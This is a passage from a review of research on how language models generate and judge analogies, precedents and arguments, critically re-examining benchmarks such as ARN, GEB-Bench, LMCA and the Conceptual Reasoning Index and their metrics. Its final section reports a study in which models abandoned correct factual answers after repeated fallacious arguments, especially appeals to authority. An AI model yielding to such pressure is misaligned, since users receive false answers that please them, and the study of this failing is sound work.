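A study of product design found that people relied more on surface features than models did, the reverse of what the results so far suggest. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) gave people and seven models a product, such as a car, and a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as a pickle. Both groups had to describe a property of the source and turn it into a new feature of the product.

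Given a pickle and a car, many people suggested bumpy, pickle-green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches and prevent corrosion. Given a cactus and a backpack, people proposed thorns to deter thieves, while a model proposed fins that collect drinking water from the air. One of the researchers rated 1,400 such ideas on a scale from 1 (copied only appearance) to 5 (copied only a mechanism or principle). People's ideas clustered near the bottom of the scale and the models' near the top.

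One person's ratings are not very reliable, particularly when the categories are "surface" and "structure". The thorny backpack, for example, arguably copies a function, since spines protect a cactus from animals. An independent count of words related to the senses and bodily action showed a difference in the same direction, but it was tiny (3.11 for people and 3.07 for models). Among the human ideas, a separate group of judges gave higher usefulness ratings to those with higher structure ratings.

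The result contradicts ARN less directly than it seems to. ARN's distractors compete with the right answer, whereas the designers had only one source and could use any part of it. Nobody had asked the designers for a sound analogy either, and a person who wants to be original may find green paint funnier than a water collector. Liu and colleagues found that models told to answer like a lazy human still transferred mostly mechanisms, but models told to think like an artist who notices appearances also proposed pickle-green cars. What a model transfers therefore depends on what the prompt leads it to look for, just as scores on GEB-Bench changed when the researchers supplied the motif.

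People's weakness here is consistent with the older experiments, in which they recognised a structural match when they saw one but seldom produced one unprompted. Models are trained on text about the chemistry of pickles and the biology of cactuses, so they have more mechanisms to draw on. This makes them promising sources of far analogies, but the study didn't test whether they can identify which of their own suggestions would work. The brine capsules, for example, are meant to preserve a car as brine preserves a cucumber. But salt water speeds up rust in steel, so the analogy is unsound even though it has a mechanism.

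### Does a shared proverb make an analogy sound?

Whether an analogy is sound depends on the conclusion drawn from it, and ARN's triples contain a shared proverb but no conclusion. McGovern and colleagues give an example in which someone looks back on the hard early days of a business and is grateful because "the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace". The parallel story is about Lily, a presenter who becomes stronger with every obstacle she meets.

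Suppose the owner of a failing firm reads about Lily and decides to keep going. Lily's story supports that decision only if the firm's difficulties would help cause later success. They might if the owner is learning from early mistakes, but if nobody wants the product, continuing only uses up savings. ARN's answer key would treat either version of the firm's story as analogous to Lily's if the writer had attached the same proverb to it. The writers also chose endings to fit their proverbs, so even many such stories would not be evidence that hardship usually leads to success.

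Some of GEB-Bench's motifs do support a conclusion. If there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least two letters must share a hole. By the same pattern, anyone who establishes that a hotel has more guests than rooms can infer that some guests will have to share. As with Norton's account of the mountains on the moon, the inference rests on the general fact, and the pigeonholes only illustrate it. Tiling does not support this kind of inference. A wall of cubbyholes and a story with a repeated sentence have the same form, but nothing about the cubbyholes follows from how the story ends.

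High scores on these tests therefore support using a model to find candidates with a common theme or pattern, which people often overlook, but they give less support to accepting the candidates it finds. ARN and GEB-Bench always include a right option, so a model never has to reject them all, and McGovern and colleagues' main measure depends only on the order of the candidates. If a model gave every parallel story 9 out of 10 and every other story 8, its mean average precision would be a perfect 1. But if only five of 20 candidates were parallel, a user who accepted every story scored above 7 would accept all 20, with a precision of 0.25.

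## Can models choose the right analogy when several are available?

A strategist often has several precedents in mind, and possibly none of them fits. ARN and GEB-Bench don't test this situation. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, by Prothit Sen, Maciej Workiewicz and Phanish Puranam (*Strategy Science*, 2026), comes closer. They gave people and models two stories followed by a business problem, and recorded which of the stories, if any, each used.

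The researchers define a useful source by comparing causal structures:

```
G(target) = the real causal structure of the target
g(target) = what the decision maker believes it to be
g(source) = the causal structure the decision maker knows from a source

A source helps if g(source) is closer to G(target) than g(target) is.
```

A manager can't look up the target's causal structure, G(target), so must compare each source with beliefs about the target that may be wrong. The experiment removes this difficulty because the researchers wrote the problems and knew each one's causal structure.

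### Two stories and two problems

One story is a version of the radiation puzzle that includes its solution, the converging beams. The other is about dolphins and illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of generalising only from cases that survived long enough to be seen. In the familiar version, swimmers report that dolphins pushed them to shore, but nobody hears from those the dolphins pushed out to sea.

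Each story matches one problem and is a distractor for the other. The Factory problem is about getting supplies to a factory in a city, and the intended solution is to split them up and have them converge on the factory. The HR (human resources) problem is about a pilot study, and the solver should notice that its results are biased and don't generalise.

The students, from a business school in France, had three minutes to read, summarise and rate each story. They then had six minutes to write as many solutions as they could to one of the problems. Of the 199 students, 92 got a hint that they could use one of the stories. Afterwards the solvers reported whether they had used a story.

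Eight models went through the same steps without the time limits. Five were standard language models (GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B) and three were reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini). Each model tried each problem 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, which makes 512 trials.

### What the students' figures show

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* reports the full counts for students who got no hint. These are the first four rows of this table, and the rest are calculated from those four. Accuracy here is the share of all students who either claimed a story when it was right or didn't claim it when it was wrong.

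| | Radiation story | Dolphin story |
|---|---|---|
| Right story, claimed (true positives) | 3 | 13 |
| Right story, not claimed (false negatives) | 45 | 46 |
| Wrong story, claimed (false positives) | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong story, not claimed (true negatives) | 55 | 48 |
| Precision | 3/7 = 0.43 | 13/13 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 3/48 = 0.06 | 13/59 = 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 58/107 = 0.54 | 61/107 = 0.57 |
| Accuracy if nobody had claimed the story | 59/107 = 0.55 | 48/107 = 0.45 |

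The study's conclusion that people are precise rests on the dolphin story. Students claimed the radiation story about as often when it was wrong (4 of 59) as when it was right (3 of 48), so there is no sign that they could tell the difference. They would have been slightly more accurate if they had all ignored it. The precision of 0.43 is also very uncertain because it comes from only seven claims, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.75. Pooling the two stories gives a precision of 0.80 (16/20) and a recall of 0.15 (16/107).

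The researchers' counts are slightly inconsistent. They define a true positive as a student who named the right story and gave the answer it leads to. But they report 13 true positives for the dolphin story, while only 20.3 per cent of students, or 12 of 59, solved the HR problem without a hint. They seem to have counted at least one student who named the right story without solving the problem.

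### The models with and without a hint

The abstract credits models with high recall and low precision, and people with the reverse. Broken down by condition, the results are less simple.

| | Without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Students: solved | Factory 6%, HR 20% | Factory 9%, HR 37% |
| Students: precision | 0.43 and 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Students: recall | 0.06 and 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
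| Models: solved | 10 to 50% | Reasoning models 60 to 100%, most others 10 to 80% |
| Models: precision | Near 0 for most | Up to about 0.90 for reasoning models |
| Models: recall | Near 0, except Gemma at 1.00 | 1.00, except Mistral at 0 |

Models had high recall only when the prompt included a hint that a story might help. Without the hint, every model except Gemma almost never claimed to have used the right story, and most models did worse than the students. The no-hint condition applies when a user describes a problem and hopes the model will bring up a relevant case from earlier in the conversation.

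Low recall is not necessarily a failure, though. Models solved between 10 and 50 per cent of the problems without a hint, and were especially good at spotting survivorship bias, which is a well-known idea. If a model already knows it, it doesn't need the dolphin analogy to solve the problem.

The near-zero precision without a hint is also hard to interpret. A model that never names the right story has zero precision if it sometimes names the wrong one, and undefined precision if it names neither. The researchers describe many false positives, but a model that ignored both stories could easily have been reported as zero too. The evidence that models misuse analogies is stronger in the hint condition, where the researchers read the models' incorrect answers.

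Perfect recall with a hint is less impressive than it sounds, since a model that claimed both stories every time would have it too:

```
16 trials where the story is right:  16 true positives,  0 false negatives
16 trials where the story is wrong:  16 false positives, 0 true negatives

recall    = 16/16 = 1.00
precision = 16/32 = 0.50
```

The students' 0.70 to 0.75 and the best reasoning models' 0.90 should therefore be compared with 0.50, not with zero.

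Mistral had the opposite problem. The researchers report an accuracy of 80 to 100 per cent for it, although its precision and recall were both zero. They call this an artefact, since a model that claims no analogies is marked correct for every wrong story it rejects. But that can't explain a score of 80 per cent, because with 16 trials of each kind and no true positives, accuracy can be at most 16/32, or 50 per cent.

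The same arithmetic means that a model with perfect recall can't have an accuracy below 50 per cent. Yet the study reports that many of the standard models scored between 20 and 50 per cent and that the hint made little difference to accuracy. The researchers must therefore have calculated the models' accuracy from a different count than the one in the students' table. They derive precision and recall from the same counts, so the models' figures for those may be affected too.

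### Coherent but wrong

The researchers read the models' 256 answers in the hint condition and found that 84, about a third, applied the wrong story. They sorted 82 of these by whether the mistake came from surface similarity or from a misreading of the causal structure.

Standard models made more surface mistakes, particularly on the HR problem. Some took the doctor's "targeted beams" and recommended "targeted training programs", although the two have only the word "targeted" in common.

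Reasoning models were more likely to get the structure wrong, which accounted for 50 to 100 per cent of their mistakes. One answer recurred. The doctor replaced a single strong beam with several smaller ones, so the company should replace its single training programme with a different one for each department, because one size does not fit all. In the notation of structure-mapping theory, the comparison looks like this:

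```
Radiation story
  SPLIT(dose, beams)
  CONVERGE(beams, tumour)
  CAUSE[SPLIT(dose, beams), SPARED(healthy tissue)]
  CAUSE[CONVERGE(beams, tumour), DESTROYED(tumour)]

The models' advice
  SPLIT(programme, departments)
  CAUSE[SPLIT(programme, departments), SUITED(training, each department)]
```

The advice keeps the splitting but drops the convergence that makes the doctor's method work. It also adds the reason that different targets need different treatment, which nothing in the story implies. The doctor splits the dose to protect the tissue along the way, and all the beams have the same target.

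Separate training for each department might still be a good idea, and many managers would accept it without the radiation story, which makes the mistake hard to catch. But the model's advice is about how to design the programme, when the problem was whether to believe the evidence for it. A company that followed the advice would still be relying on a pilot with biased results.

The researchers' view of these mistakes changed as they tested more models. In an earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) tested only GPT-4, in 60 trials. They concluded that the model's mistakes came largely from surface similarity, while people's came more often from misreading the structure. After they added reasoning models, structural mistakes were no longer made mainly by people. Students in the later study also made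 many surface mistakes on the HR problem.

### What the hint invites

The researchers suspect that models treat a hint as an instruction to produce an analogy, whether or not one fits. This plausibly explains the wrong answers, but the experiment can't establish it. The hint was that solvers could use one of the two stories, and one of them always fit, so a model that looked for the better one was interpreting the prompt reasonably. Testing whether models overuse analogies would have required problems that neither story fits.

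Such problems could lower precision a great deal. Imagine a model that always picks a story and picks the right one 90 per cent of the time when there is one:

```
100 problems, all with a matching story:    90 right claims / 100 claims = 0.90
100 problems, 50 with a matching story:     45 right claims / 100 claims = 0.45
```

The model's recall is the same in both cases. Its precision of 0.90 on the study's problems therefore doesn't carry over to strategy work, where the list may not include a good precedent.

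Some systems are designed to have a model choose an analogy. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a chatbot for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library that answers visitors' questions about modern subjects such as social media and electric cars. Its designers thought that refusing such questions would be unengaging, so a model picks one of 108 historical stories, based on their titles and one-line summaries, and writes a short reason why the story is relevant. A second model then answers in character, using the full story. Because the system doesn't repeat stories, a later question on the same subject in that conversation has to get a different analogy, even if the first was the best one available. This does little harm in a museum, but in a planning department the same design would supply a precedent and a reason for it whatever the question was.

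### Scoring, sample size and self-reports

GPT-5, which was not one of the eight models, judged whether each answer solved the problem. It gave credit for how many steps of the intended causal pattern appeared in the answer and whether they were in the right order, so an answer that solved the problem another way would score badly. GPT-5's scoring agreed with the researchers' earlier hand coding on 82 per cent of students' answers and up to 93 per cent of models' answers.

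Agreement on 82 per cent of students' answers is weaker support than it seems. According to the published percentages, only 36 of the 199 students solved their problem, so a scorer that failed everyone would also have agreed with GPT-5 on 82 per cent of answers (163 of 199). The researchers did find the same overall pattern with stricter and more lenient thresholds.

A model's ratings can also depend on how researchers set it up. In *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated analogies from 1 to 3 on several qualities, including whether the source and target correspond structurally. Its ratings became more stable after the researchers added ten scored examples covering the whole range. They also had seven graduate students rate 45 analogies as a check.

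Precision and recall in the strategy study depend on solvers' own reports of which stories they used. A model may use a story without reporting it, or report one it didn't use because the wording of the question implies that it should have. Comparing answers with and without the stories would show whether the stories made a difference, but the study had no condition without them.

The small number of trials is another weakness. With 16 per cell, one answer moves a score by about six percentage points. More trials would make the scores more precise but not more general, because all 512 answers concern the same two problems. Repeating one prompt 16 times measures how consistently a model responds to it. The researchers advise caution in interpreting the models' confidence intervals because the answers aren't independent.

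They also acknowledge that real analogies fit to varying degrees, whereas each of their problems had one right story and one wrong one. A company might have dozens of possible analogies, several of them partly useful. The students were novices in strategy and had six minutes to write, so managers with more time might recall more. However, the Vietnam precedents show that experience doesn't always make people more selective.

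### Would newer models do better?

The models date from 2023 to 2025, and several were small or inexpensive even then. The solution rates and the precision of reasoning models are the results most likely to be out of date. Grok 3 mini solved every problem when it had a hint, and it was more precise than the students on the survivorship-bias story. It was therefore already doubtful that people choose between analogies more reliably than the best model in the study. The researchers call their findings a snapshot, but they recommend leaving the final choice to people for now.

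Surface mistakes like the targeted beams may also have become rarer, since the reasoning models made fewer of them. The structural mistakes may persist longer, because they appeared in the models that reasoned most, and a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to infer a connection that doesn't exist.

Newer models are not always better at strategy. Another study found that the strategic decisions of leading models improved strongly through early 2025 and then got worse, according to a summary of the journal's special issue by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division. The models tended to favour established businesses over new opportunities when allocating resources. That study wasn't about analogies, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment before assuming that newer models no longer have the problem.

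Nobody appears to have published a replication. In June 2026 the publisher's record for *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* listed only two items citing it, one in the same journal issue. A useful replication would need many more problems, some with no matching story, and a hint that explicitly allows the solver to reject both stories.

### Precedents for current events

A model comparing two stories it has been given has little to retrieve, but finding a historical precedent means choosing from all of history. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Past Meets Present*, gave models a description of an event and asked for an analogous earlier event, such as the 1918 influenza pandemic for COVID-19.

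They used 20 events with well-known precedents and 160 without. Models did better on the well-known ones, probably because the comparisons had appeared in their training text. For the other 160 there was no answer key, so the researchers needed another way to judge fit. They had GPT-4 summarise each event's topic, background, process and result, and rate how similar the two events were on each from 1 to 4. A formula then combined these ratings with a penalty for shared words:

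```
score = sum of  weight × similarity × max(0.35 − word overlap, 0)

weights:  topic 0.5    background 1    process 2    result 2
highest possible score:  (0.5 + 1 + 2 + 2) × 4 × 0.35 = 7.7
```

The penalty favours far analogies over near ones, even when the near ones are sounder. A pair of events with a process rating of 3 and a word overlap of 0.10 gets 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 points for process, while a pair with a perfect rating of 4 and an overlap of 0.20 gets only 2 × 4 × 0.15 = 1.2. An analogy between two pandemics may lose points because people describe pandemics in similar words.

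The scores correlated well (about 0.7) with rankings by three annotators. But Li and colleagues chose the weights and the 0.35 threshold to maximise that correlation on analogies for the same 20 well-known events, so it may be lower for other events. The scores also give at least half their weight to how the events unfolded and ended. A government looking for a precedent during a crisis doesn't yet know how the crisis will end, and wants the precedent to help predict that.

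These are the average scores for the 160 events:

| How the precedent was found | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the event with the most similar description from a database | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Let the model choose from the ten most similar | 3.21 | 3.60 |
| Ask the model to name a precedent | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Let the model propose five, then choose or start again | 3.93 | 3.91 |

Letting a model choose from the ten most similar events gave worse results than taking the first on the list. The events GPT-3.5 chose were less similar to the original in topic, background, process and result. Li and colleagues suggest that long descriptions made the choice harder. In a separate test where models chose from candidates they had proposed, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than a random pick, while Llama 2 7B did hardly any better.

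The method in the last row scored highest, and annotators from a history department also ranked it first among four ways of generating precedents, though a ranking doesn't establish that any of the precedents was good enough to use. The models could reject all five candidates and start again, but they did so for only about one in ten events. Forcing GPT-3.5 to reconsider twice before answering raised its score from 3.93 to 4.03, but forcing it to reconsider five times lowered the score to 3.85. The researchers did not assess the reasons the models gave for their choices.

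Li and colleagues also wrote two opposing descriptions of each of several controversial events. For Edward Snowden's leak of US surveillance secrets, GPT-3.5 gave the Pentagon Papers as the analogy both times, whether he was described as a defender of privacy or a traitor. For the toppling of statues in 2020, the model named the civil rights movement when the description stressed racial equality, and China's Cultural Revolution when it stressed the erasure of history.

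The January 2021 attack on the US Capitol was compared to the storming of the Bastille in one version and to the Reichstag fire in the other. The second description stressed that rioters were trying to overturn a legitimate election. The clearest similarity between the Capitol attack and the Reichstag fire is that both targeted a parliament building. But the 1933 fire is best known because the German government used it as a reason to suspend civil liberties. A reader who relied on that precedent would expect the people already in power to exploit the Capitol attack, and nothing in the description supported this.

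## Can models judge arguments that have no answer key?

On the day of the Capitol attack, nobody could have marked the Reichstag comparison right or wrong, because it implied a prediction about what those in power would do next. Most analogies in strategy also depend on predictions that can't be checked yet. For example, the drone maker has to choose its pricing before anyone knows how many hours its customers will fly.

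Researchers who want to score judgments of such arguments need a substitute for an answer key. They can construct cases and decide the causes themselves, as in the strategy study's Factory and HR problems, but the judge then has few facts to find out. Expert ratings can cover real disputes, but they make the experts' opinion the standard. Checking whether a model's answers agree with one another requires no experts, but it can only show that something is wrong. Waiting for the outcome takes years, and the outcome tests the conclusion more than the analogy. A firm that copied Rolls-Royce's pricing for bad reasons might still prosper because its main rival went bankrupt.

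### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used expert ratings to test conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning by argument about questions that no practical test or proof can settle. Whether people have free will is one such question, and what makes a voting rule fair is another. Philosophers seldom settle these questions, but they often agree on which objections are important. The dataset, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), therefore consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

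| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
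| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The overall rating starts from strength multiplied by centrality, so a devastating attack (strength 0.9) on a side issue (centrality 0.1) refutes only about 0.09 of the position. Critiques get no strength for citing what most philosophers think, and little for calling a plausible claim unjustified without giving a reason. Under these rules, a critic who said only that two cases differ would score close to zero.

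One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since reporting a person's belief doesn't endorse it. Another critique is that the hidden moral claim is in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

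Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. The word "ought" appears in the first premise, but it doesn't play the role the critique requires. Cooper and colleagues call the model's mistake a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. It resembles the surface errors in the strategy study, where models linked "targeted beams" to "targeted training".

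### Scoring a model against the raters

The main measure in the 2025 paper, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares how experts and a model order critiques of the same position. Here is an invented example with three critiques:

```
              Expert    Model
Critique A     0.90      0.60
Critique B     0.50      0.30
Critique C     0.40      0.70

A and B:  right order                    0
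A and C:  wrong order    0.90 − 0.40  =  0.50
B and C:  wrong order    0.50 − 0.40  =  0.10

error = (0 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.20
```

The model got two of the three pairs wrong, but the penalty for its mistake on B and C is small because the expert saw hardly any difference between them. If the model gives two critiques the same rating, the penalty is half what it would be for putting them in the wrong order.

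Across 856 pairs, random guessing had an error of 0.173 and the best model, GPT-5, 0.080. Random guessing gets half of the weighted comparisons wrong on average, so an error of 0.080 means GPT-5 got about 23 per cent wrong. Many of the earlier experiments on analogy used GPT-4, which had an error of 0.152, not much better than guessing.

Extra "thinking" did not make the models more accurate overall. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both differences are well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. However, their prompt told every model to think step by step, so the study did not include a comparison with no reasoning.

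### How far the raters agree

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 dataset, and the ranking errors are measured against her ratings alone. A model's score therefore measures how closely the model agrees with one expert, which is useful only if other experts would agree with her.

To check this, the researchers used a second measure, the average difference between two sets of ratings across the scales. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Before discussing the critiques, the two experts were about two-thirds as far apart as an expert and the best model.

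In a separate exercise, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from the same average by 0.169. The human differences are slightly understated because each rater's own final rating is part of that average.

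The raters largely agreed about the strength of some critiques even when they held opposite views on the conclusion. This agreement is the best evidence that the strength of an argument can be rated at all. But the raters were a small group who worked on the same project, and people with other training might have different standards.

Models may also match the ratings easily by recognising the researchers' writing style rather than following the arguments. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong.

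### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA had grown by August 2026, when Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined it with two other tests. The numbers in the two publications are easy to confuse, particularly the 1,458 ratings in the first and the 1,461 critiques in the second:

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
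| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

The LMCA score is also calculated differently now. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better, unlike with ranking error. The three invented critiques above would give a correlation of about 0.09, or a score of 9.

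Because people's ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85 on correlation. This ceiling can't be compared with GPT-5's ranking error of 0.080, which is a different measure.

Neither measure penalises a model for rating critiques too high. If it rated every critique 0.2 too high, the order and the correlation would stay the same, but a user who accepted every critique rated above 0.5 would accept too many. In 2025 only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3.

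The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives 60 per cent of its weight to LMCA, 20 per cent to ACCoRD, which tests consistency, and 20 per cent to DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Its questions concern situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model has to deal with copies of itself.

```
index   = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench
ceiling = 0.6 × 85   + 0.2 × 100    + 0.2 × 100    = 91
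```

As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Anthropic also collaborated on the index with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling on LMCA about a year later.

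The headline score probably makes models look better at judging arguments than they are, because DTBench, one of its three parts, is almost solved: Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Epoch AI puts random guessing at 40 per cent, which the index counts as zero, so 98 per cent becomes about 97 points if the scale is linear. A model with that DTBench score could reach 73.6 overall with a weighted average of only 68 on the other two parts.

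### Checking a model against itself

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers to related questions could all be true together. For example, two things can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The researchers put one question to a model and a related question to a fresh copy of it, then compare the answers. Applied to the drone maker, a check might look like this:

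```
A = customers will fly enough hours to cover the fleet's cost
B = no rival will offer a lower price

consistent:      P(A) = 0.60     P(A and B) = 0.45
inconsistent:    P(A) = 0.60     P(A and B) = 0.70
```

At least one answer in the second row is wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing how many hours customers will fly. All the checks use either probabilities like these or orders of preference. Language models generated almost 14,000 checks of 18 types, and an automated process filtered them. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers then reviewed and approved.

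Passing the consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing it. A model would pass if it answered 0.5 to both questions about the drone maker, or if it accepted everything the comparison with Rolls-Royce suggested.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) introduces another check, which measures how often a model applies a concept the same way when it generates a text and when it evaluates one. Researchers could easily adapt this to analogies by asking a model to write a superficial analogy, then asking the same model in a new conversation whether the analogy holds. If it answers yes, the model has made a mistake in either the writing or the judging.

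### Indirect evidence about analogies

Neither LMCA publication gives a separate score for arguments by analogy, so the index is only indirect evidence of how well models judge them. A model that can tell a central objection from a side issue has part of the skill needed to judge an analogy, which also involves deciding which differences matter. But it could do well on voting rules and decision theory and still accept bad precedents.

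Some positions in LMCA do rest on analogies. One compares choosing a deaf child through IVF with deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it leaves some particular person worse off. Deafening a baby does this, but the child born from the chosen embryo would otherwise not have existed. The critique thus points to a relation that the source has and the target lacks. The raters found it hard to decide how much credit to give the critique, because that view is intuitively appealing but faces well-known objections.

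Four raters still disagreed about another comparison after discussing it. The position is that a lack of money doesn't reduce anybody's freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They understood both cases equally well but differed on how compelling they found the comparison. On an item like this, a model that disagrees with the average rating hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

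Scores on one kind of expert judgment also transfer poorly to another. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. They had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgments made with strong confidence. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with 77 per cent of the resulting 92 preferences. Claude Fable 5, which got 98 per cent of the decision-theory questions right, agreed with 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

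Keeping only confident judgments makes the key more reliable but removes the cases experts find hardest. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from machine-learning papers and used a broader key, the soundness scores reviewers had given those papers.

### Spotting fallacies

Fallacy tests seem to measure the judgment of analogies more directly, because lists of fallacies usually include false analogy. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected 502 flawed posts from a Reddit forum and sorted them into 14 types. False analogy was one of the three most common, along with false premise and equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning during an argument. A post could get more than one label. The researchers labelled one post as both equivocation and false analogy. In it, a doctor has told a couple they are going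 to have a "sun", and the writer asks how to harness its energy at the birth.

Xu and colleagues tested nine models on deciding whether a statement contained a fallacy and on naming the fallacy's type. Reasoning models were generally good at naming types but often did worse at detection, because they overanalysed statements and found fallacies where there were none. A model that judged analogies this way would reject many sound ones, and so have low recall, even if it also rejected every superficial one.

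The posts have little in common with the arguments that experts dispute. Readers of the "sun" post know that babies don't generate solar power, so they only have to notice the pun. People arguing over IVF or Vietnam may notice every difference between the cases being compared and still disagree about which ones matter. A label also explains little. If a model only calls the razor comparison a "false analogy", the drone maker doesn't learn which relation is missing or which conclusions the comparison still supports.

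### Asking instead of judging

Critical questions, such as those in Walton's scheme, avoid some of these problems because a model can generate a question about a relation without deciding whether the target has it. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) give the example of someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, was fine, and concludes that a friend doesn't need any today. A critic might ask whether the weather will be the same, whether the two people have similar skin, or whether the speaker ever needed sunscreen on a similar day.

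The researchers collected 220 passages from real debates and produced almost 5,000 questions about them, some from Walton's templates and some from a Llama model. Journalists and fact-checkers judged 61 per cent of the questions useful, meaning the answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Another 23 per cent were valid but unlikely to challenge anything, and 16 per cent were invalid, for instance because they were too general or unrelated to the passage.

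Calvo Figueras and Agerri then tested whether models could do this sorting. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who applied the guidelines separately reached 0.54, while none of the three models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got above 0.1. When Claude only had to match each question to one with the same meaning that people had already sorted, and copy its label, its agreement with people doing the same matching was 0.57. This suggests that Claude could recognise when two questions asked the same thing but could not tell which questions threatened the argument.

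Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so newer models may well be better at this. A model's list of critical questions can also be useful without its assessment of which ones are important, because the drone maker's staff can read ten questions and quickly drop the ones they have already answered.

### Labels and pressure

A judge who follows the argument should give the same verdict whoever wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Some read that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that a human and an AI had written them together. A control group got no information about the source. Three models rated the same comments under the same labels.

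| | No fallacy | Fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is people's average rating of comments without a fallacy across all labels, since the labels hardly affected those ratings. People were much more lenient towards fallacies when they thought a human had written the comment, with or without AI help. The labels did not reliably affect the models' ratings.

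However, resisting a label doesn't show that a model judges well, since people who saw no label separated good comments from bad ones more clearly than any model did. Claude rated even the comments without a fallacy below the midpoint of the scale, which resembles the false alarms in the Reddit test. None of the eight fallacies was a false analogy, and the labels put no pressure on the models to agree.

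A user attached to a precedent exerts such pressure by defending it again whenever the model objects. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested something similar with factual questions. They kept only the cases where a model first answered correctly and then did not accept a false claim stated without an argument, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the claim and repeated the original question after each one.

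On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided the wrong answer through all three rounds 71 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 45 per cent for the small Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 was especially vulnerable to appeals to authority, withstanding them only 39 per cent of the time. The models were already old when Shen and colleagues tested them in mid-2025. The arguments also used invented facts, so a model that changed its answer may have been responding to false evidence more than to a fallacy.

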